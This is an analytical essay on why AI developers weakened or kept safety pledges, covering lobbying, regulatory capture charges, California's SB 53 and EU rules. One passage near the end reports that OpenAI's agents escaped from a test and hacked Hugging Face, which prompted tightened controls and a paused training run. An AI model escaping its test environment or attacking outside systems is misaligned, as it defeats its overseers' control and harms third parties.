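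The vagueness may have helped to attract signatures from competing companies, but it also let an executive sign the letter and still oppose every bill that followed. The reasoning behind the letter is more convincing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that industry leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to test, lost business tripled the cost of acting alone, and a law that applied to every developer removed the extra cost.

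*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. David Sacks, who had helped keep President Trump's June order voluntary, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that the rules would serve the industry they were supposed to restrain.

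The charge is plausible for rules with high fixed costs. If assessments and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, and 20 per cent for one with $100 million. A revenue threshold like SB 53's $500 million would largely solve this. The charge is less plausible for the waiting period, which would first delay whichever developer was ahead, although those behind would have to wait in turn.

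Sacks would have a better case against some of Anthropic's other requests. Willison reports that the company called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A crackdown would protect Anthropic from low-cost competitors, regardless of its effect on safety. Anthropic said in the same statement that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

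US companies must report how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. These records don't show whether the companies spent the money asking for rules, opposing them or seeking contracts.

Developers' positions on particular bills are more informative, and they differ. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and wanted federal rules instead. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed SB 53 a year later. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that opposes state AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports AI safeguards. This split is hard to reconcile with the claim that a united industry has captured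 AI policy.

The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation justified. Williams and Freund criticise Anthropic more mildly, arguing that if it really thinks only regulation can solve the problem of competition, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

A subtler kind of capture may already have happened. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the US think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Developers could benefit from those laws without writing them. But legislators may also have copied existing practice because they knew it was feasible, and it is easier to strengthen a weak law than to pass one.

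### What the timing suggests

Fear of a US federal law is a poor explanation for what developers did. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order three weeks before the Seoul deadline, which gave developers less reason to placate the federal government. Several published their first safety policies anyway. But the EU's law was on its way by then, and California was working on a replacement for SB 1047, so developers still faced the threat of regulation elsewhere.

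Statutes have had a clearer effect on the documents developers publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Statutes should affect documents most, because a compliance team can write a framework without delaying a model.

Developers took their most expensive safety measures after discoveries about their own models. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a model was dangerous, and it limited the release of Mythos in April 2026 because of what the model could do. OpenAI acted after its agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company tightened the limits on its research systems and paused its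 largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

Even this pause was not purely voluntary, because OpenAI had reported the incident to the EU and the White House had shown in June that it could shut down a model overnight. The pause was also limited, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

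Competition best explains why developers weakened their pledges, partly because they gave that reason themselves. The fading threat of federal regulation may also have contributed, and the two causes are hard to separate because both were present between early 2025 and early 2026. But California and the EU were introducing binding rules during the same months, and developers still withdrew their promises to pause. California's SB 53 does not require developers to pause, and the EU's rules let them make the first judgement of what risk is acceptable. Developers did expand their reporting and publication, which the laws require, over the same period. When OpenAI stopped its training run in August, its competitors were free to continue theirs.
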